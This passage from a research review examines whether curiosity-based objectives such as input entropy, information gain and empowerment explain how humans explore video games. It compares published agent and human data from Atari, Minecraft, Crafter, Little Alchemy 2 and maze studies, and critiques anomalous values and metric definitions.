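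Base-2 logarithms would remove the conflict, but the Minecraft values make this explanation less likely. An agent can't fill more buckets than it has frames, so with 12 million frames the natural-logarithm entropy can't exceed ln 12,000,000, or 16.30. The random agent's published value is 16.23, just under the limit, as one would expect if random camera movements made nearly every frame look different. In base 2, the limit would be 23.5, and the value's closeness to 16.30 would be a coincidence.

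The remaining possibility is that the program calculated human similarity differently. For example, it might have divided the number of shared buckets by the number of human buckets instead of by the union. The agent's total would then no longer limit the result, so 0.0346 would be possible. This would also help explain how three agents with very different totals could get the same value, since they might all have reached the same easily accessible part of the human screens.

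This is only a guess. If it is right, the measure is the share of human screens that an agent reached, which can only rise as the agent sees more screens. The built-in connection with input entropy would then be stronger than the printed formula suggests. Running Matusch and colleagues' published code on the Breakout recordings would show which explanation is correct.

The error could also change the correlations. Lowering the three agents' values to the maximum their entropies allow with 250,000 human frames, and leaving out the no-op agent, would reduce input entropy's correlation in Breakout from 0.80 to −0.16 and task reward's from 0.69 to −0.56. The Breakout results aren't firm evidence for either objective until someone explains the three identical values.

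## Whether agents trained on these objectives play like people

The idea that curiosity explains human play can mean that people reach high values of an intrinsic objective when they play, that people who reach higher values explore more successfully, or that an agent trained to maximise the objective behaves like a person. Designers need evidence for the third claim to decide what to train an agent on, and it doesn't follow from the other two. For example, professional footballers may run further in a match than amateurs, and the best professionals may run furthest, but someone who only tried to run as far as possible would not play like a footballer.

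The 2020 correlations between intrinsic objectives and human similarity don't establish whether agents trained on these objectives play like people, because they compare agents with one another and depend heavily on the agent that does nothing. But Matusch and colleagues trained their agents on different signals, so their results also show which signal's agents overlapped most with human players in the screens they saw.

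### The 2020 agents by training signal

These are the human similarity values, with ICM before RND where there are two:

| Game | Random | Task reward only (PPO) | Curiosity only | Curiosity and task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.0247 | 0.0317 | 0.0346, 0.0346 | 0.0346, 0.0263 |
| Seaquest | 0.0031 | 0.0015 | 0.0034, 0.0035 | 0.0037, 0.0032 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0.0069 | 0.0070 | 0.0063, 0.0081 | 0.0075, 0.0120 |
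| Minecraft (RND only) | 0.00003 | 0.00003 | 0.00004 | 0.00003 |

Six of the seven curiosity-only values are higher than PPO's in the same game. For curiosity with task reward, five of the seven values are higher than PPO's, one is lower and one is equal at the printed precision.

This pattern only weakly favours curiosity. In Montezuma's Revenge, the two curiosity-only agents average 0.0072, barely above PPO's 0.0070. In Breakout, the two agents' values are higher than their entropies should allow. The gap is large in Seaquest, but mainly because PPO did worse than the random agent, which the curiosity-only agents beat by only about 11 percent.

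PPO and the curiosity agents differed in their code as well as their reward. Matusch and colleagues took ICM and RND from code that OpenAI had published, and PPO from a separate collection called stable-baselines. Two versions of the same learning algorithm can have different settings, and this may have affected which screens the agents reached.

A fairer comparison is between each curiosity agent and the same agent trained with task reward as well. Adding task reward raised human similarity in three cases, lowered it in three and left it unchanged in one. Similarity never fell for ICM, but it fell for RND in three of its four games. Each case had only one training run, so the results don't clearly show whether task reward makes a curious agent more or less like the human players.

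Human judges might give a clearer answer about whether these agents play like people. Judges seldom mistook simulated hands trained only on task reward for people, but those tests included no curiosity agents, so they don't show whether curiosity would do any better.

### People and agents in the same game

Lidayan and colleagues compared people and agents in Crafter, a simplified, two-dimensional relative of Minecraft. The results changed in one important way between the 2025 preprint and the 2026 journal version. Players gather food and water, collect materials, make tools and fight monsters. Some achievements depend on others. For example, a player needs wood to make a pickaxe and the pickaxe to mine coal. A player whose health runs out starts again with nothing in a new random world.

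The researchers analysed the play of 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12, none of whom had seen the game before. They showed everyone a short video about the controller but set no goal and displayed no score. Participants could play for up to 20 minutes, and adults took over 2,700 actions on average, while children took over 1,300. Unlike the recordings in the 2020 study, these show what people do without an assigned task.

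The researchers trained three kinds of agent, each for 13 runs of a million steps. APT earns reward for spreading its experience over many different states, which is a form of input entropy. NovelD earns reward for crossing from familiar into unfamiliar territory. Lidayan and colleagues treat this as a form of information gain, although NovelD measures familiarity with RND, which Matusch and colleagues count as a form of input entropy. The third agent had a hand-made reward of one point each time it reached an achievement for the first time in a life, and it gained or lost 0.1 points when its health rose or fell. The researchers didn't train an agent on empowerment because calculating it at this scale takes too much computing power.

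Five scores measured exploration. Two are per-life averages of the share of achievements reached and the share of the map visited. The other three cover the whole session and measure the share of achievements reached at least once, how broadly the player progressed through the achievement tree, and how deeply.

Adults beat both curiosity agents on all five scores. The agent with the hand-made reward matched the adults on achievements per life, which is nearly what it was rewarded for. NovelD did about as well as the children on everything except map coverage, where the children beat every agent. APT did worse than the children on every score except breadth.

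The agents also had far more practice. They took a million steps, about 370 times as many as the average adult and about 770 times as many as the average child. In the preprint, Lidayan and colleagues report that agents needed more than 100 times as many interactions with the game as people did to reach similar scores.

The agents' scores cover their play throughout training, not just at the end. The researchers took 25 episodes from each agent, spread evenly over its training, to get about as many as the people had played. The agents chose all their actions at random at the start, and the share of random actions fell gradually to 1 percent over the first quarter of training. Episodes from that period probably lowered the agents' scores. People were also learning as they played, so including early episodes isn't unreasonable, but the last few would be a better guide to the behaviour that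 each reward produces.

Players can get equal scores while playing differently, and the study doesn't compare their routes or movements. No judges watched the recordings either. The curiosity agents' lower scores are a good reason to doubt that they play like adults, but NovelD's scores are not evidence that it plays like a child. The recordings of people are public, so another researcher could train the agents again and compare their actions with those people chose in the same states.

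### Which objectives go with good exploration

Adults scored higher than every trained agent on the intrinsic objectives of input entropy, information gain and empowerment. APT ended up with lower entropy than the other two trained agents, even though it was designed to maximize entropy.

The likely reason is that APT's reward depended on everything in the agent's view, while the researchers calculated entropy from a much shorter description: what the player is facing, what the player is carrying, and any rise in health, food, water or energy. APT could earn reward for seeing trees in many different positions, but those positions didn't affect the researchers' measure. The experiment therefore didn't test an agent that maximised the quantity the researchers measured in people.

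All three objectives rose with the achievement-based scores among adults, but only input entropy and empowerment did among children. The preprint had reported no link between information gain and these scores in either group. Both versions analyse the same number of adults and children and use the same formula, so the change presumably comes from the statistical analysis, and the link between information gain and adults' scores may be fragile.

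Even the revised result is less favourable to information gain than the 2020 study, in which it correlated at 0.79 with human similarity. Part of the explanation may be the formula. Let N_e(s, a) be the number of times that a player has taken action *a* in state *s* by the end of episode *e*. The information gain for that episode is

IG_e = Σ_s,a [ ln(1 + N_e(s, a)) − ln(1 + N_e−1(s, a)) ] / Σ_s,a [ N_e(s, a) − N_e−1(s, a) ]

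The numerator is the total amount the player learned in the episode, assuming each repetition teaches less than the one before. The denominator is the number of actions in the episode. The final value is the average of this ratio over all episodes.

Suppose a player tries ten different things once each. The total on the top line is 10 × ln 2, or 6.9, and the average per action is 0.69, the highest possible. If the player then repeats each of them ten more times in the same episode, the total rises to 24.8, but the average falls to 0.23. In the 2020 study, every agent in a game played for the same number of frames, so totals and averages would have ranked the agents in the same order. People in Crafter played for different lengths of time, so the two measures can rank them differently.

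The Crafter formula also doesn't account for what an action achieves. Trying to make a sword without any wood does nothing, but it counts in full if the player hasn't tried it in that state before. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that this is why information gain did not track the children's scores. The children had about as much information gain as the adults but achieved less, perhaps because they had a poorer idea of what would work.

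The other differences between the studies are at least as large. In the 2020 study, almost any movement changes the bucket. The Crafter states leave out the player's position, and the researchers also excluded movements from the count. Achievements measure progress by any route, which human similarity does not. The 2020 study compares agents, including the one that does nothing, while the Crafter study compares people, all of whom were active.

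Input entropy and empowerment correlate with achievements partly because of how they are defined. The player's inventory is part of the state, so collecting a new material or making a new tool earns an achievement and also leads to new states, which tends to raise entropy. Total empowerment tends to rise too, because it is a sum over all states. A person who plays for longer also has more time to increase all three.

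Lidayan and colleagues also tracked the objectives over time. Input entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment rose steadily, so they suggest that entropy could guide exploration early on and empowerment could guide it later. But both objectives rose in every group, including agents that weren't trained on either, so the curves may reflect how the game offers more possibilities as play continues more than what any group was trying to do.

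### What human players seem to be after

Players' individual choices are better evidence of their motives than session totals. *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analysed the choices of 29,493 people who played Little Alchemy 2 online. Players start with earth, fire, water and air, and combine two elements at a time to make new ones, such as lava from earth and fire. There are 720 elements, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs produce anything. The game offers no outside reward, yet 563 people tried more than 1,000 combinations.

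Brändle and colleagues define an element's empowerment as the number of different elements a player can make by combining it with others. "Human" leads to 83 elements and "alien" to one. This count is simpler than the mutual information used in the other studies, but it is based on the same idea of having many options.

Players were more likely to use a new element immediately if it was empowering, a tendency that didn't appear in simulated random choices. They were also more likely to keep playing after making empowering elements. Success by itself made them less likely to continue, perhaps because people like to stop after doing well. A mixture of empowerment and a preference for elements they had seldom used fitted their choices best.

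The researchers also had simple programs play the game for 200 turns. A program that chose combinations by their true empowerment found more elements than people did, and one that favored seldom-used elements found fewer. The empowerment program had an unfair advantage because it had information about which combinations would work. Still, a program that follows only one of the motives that influence people won't necessarily play like them.

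People may also set goals of their own. Many of the children in the Crafter study talked to themselves as they played, and on average about 21 percent of their remarks expressed a goal, such as getting meat or stone. Among the ten children who said enough to analyse, those who mentioned goals more often reached more achievements per life, with a correlation of 0.80. The sample is very small, though, and keen players may simply talk more about what they want. But if goals matter, none of the three intrinsic objectives captures them directly, because an agent can maximise any of the three without choosing something specific to aim for.

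Having a goal may also change how people search. In *Exploring Exploration*, Kosoy, Collins and colleagues (2020) had young children move through three-dimensional mazes in DeepMind Lab, using a controller with the same four actions an agent would have. The children first explored a maze freely, then searched for a sweet in a maze with the same layout. The researchers compared each choice at a junction with depth-first search, which follows a path to its end and then returns to the most recent junction with an untried branch. The children's choices matched depth-first search 90 percent of the time in free exploration and 96 percent in the search for the sweet.

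Children who had explored the most, covering up to 71 percent of the maze, later found the sweet in 66 steps on average, while those who had covered only about 22 percent needed 95. Kosoy and colleagues suggest that the children built a mental map during free exploration and used it later. But the search for the sweet always came after free exploration, so practice could explain the children's more systematic choices in the search just as well as having a goal could.

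Kosoy and colleagues contrast this systematic search with the exploration of agents that receive curiosity rewards, which typically have to find a new area by chance before the reward leads them to return to it. They expected most reinforcement learning agents to search less systematically than the children. This is plausible, but their preliminary results compare the children only with the search method, not with any trained agent.

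### Training an agent to seek control

Matusch et al. and Lidayan et al. both recommend combining empowerment with another objective. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025) tried this in *From Curiosity to Competence*, using a small grid world with walls, deadly lava, and ice on which the agent can't control where it ends up.

An agent trained on information gain alone discovered the most states, but it often slid into the lava because it kept trying to predict its random movements on the ice. An agent trained on empowerment alone never left its starting state. An agent trained on the sum of the two rewards explored most of the grid and avoided the ice once it learned that it couldn't control its movements there.

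Empowerment is associated with good exploration in people, but an agent trained on it stands still, probably because the two studies use it differently. Lidayan and colleagues add up the empowerment of all the different states in a player's record, so ten states that offer control count for ten times as much as one. Mantiuk and colleagues reward the agent at every step according to its current state, so it gets as much reward by staying in one such state as by visiting ten. An objective that tracks exploration in recordings of play can therefore reward idleness when it is used to train an agent.

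Mantiuk and colleagues repeated the experiment with Dreamer, an agent that learns its own compressed description of the game from images. With empowerment alone, it explored only the corner where it started. Combining the two objectives still helped, but less than before. These experiments involved no human players, and the researchers say a comparison with human behaviour is still essential.

### What people already know

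The gap between people and agents may have less to do with what they want than with what they know. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a platform game that resembles Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to fetch a key and reach a door. They then changed how things looked without changing the rules, the reward or the shortest route. They recruited 120 people for each version and told them to finish quickly, but not what the goal was:

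| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Different states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Plain blocks in place of recognisable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| No two platforms or ladders alike, textured background | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| All of these cues hidden | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

With all the cues hidden, people's routes looked almost random. Many gave up, and the researchers had to raise the pay to keep others playing, so the average of 20 minutes probably understates how hard this version was.

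The players presumably wanted the same thing in every version, which was to finish and get paid, yet they visited nine times as many states when they couldn't recognise anything. Their input entropy would probably have risen too. In this experiment, visiting many different states was a sign that players were lost rather than curious.

Dubey and colleagues also tested an agent that used the same curiosity method as ICM, in a simpler game where a robot has to reach a princess. People needed about 3,000 actions with the normal pictures and 6,500 with meaningless ones. The agent needed about 4 million in both cases, which is over 1,300 times as many as people with the normal pictures and about 600 times as many as people with the meaningless ones. So recognising the pictures explains only a small part of the gap in this game. People who saw meaningless pictures could still use a lot of other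 knowledge, such as that things fall, that the left arrow key usually moves a character left, and that games tend to have goals.

Knowledge can also make people explore less. In another version of the princess game, Dubey and colleagues hid extra rewards in the empty space. The 30 people who played it went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A random agent collected almost four times as much reward as they did. An agent that played like these people would also miss the hidden rewards.

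In Crafter, Lidayan and colleagues tried to reduce the agents' disadvantage by giving them a label for each object in view instead of a picture. The agent then doesn't have to learn what a tree looks like, but it still has to learn that trees supply wood. Previous experience of Minecraft made little difference to people's performance, so the knowledge that helped them was probably more general. Similarly, *Uncertainty-driven little alchemists* raises the possibility that children explore differently from adults because they have different experience and assumptions.

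However, knowledge and motive partly overlap as explanations. When Brändle and colleagues removed the recognisable meanings from their game, players no longer favoured empowering elements. People can guess that "human" will be more useful than "alien" only if they know what the words mean, so they need knowledge to pursue empowerment. But as Lidayan and colleagues point out in the preprint, knowledge is useless to a reinforcement learning agent without an objective.

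Comparing curiosity agents with people playing the version in which all the cues are hidden could help separate the two explanations. If the agents' routes were much closer to these people's routes than to those of people playing the original, missing knowledge would explain much of the difference. If they were equally far from both groups' routes, the objective or the learning algorithm would be the more likely cause. Dubey and colleagues recorded every player's position at each step, so the human data for this comparison already exist. They didn't test agents on that game because it was too hard for the ones available in 2018.
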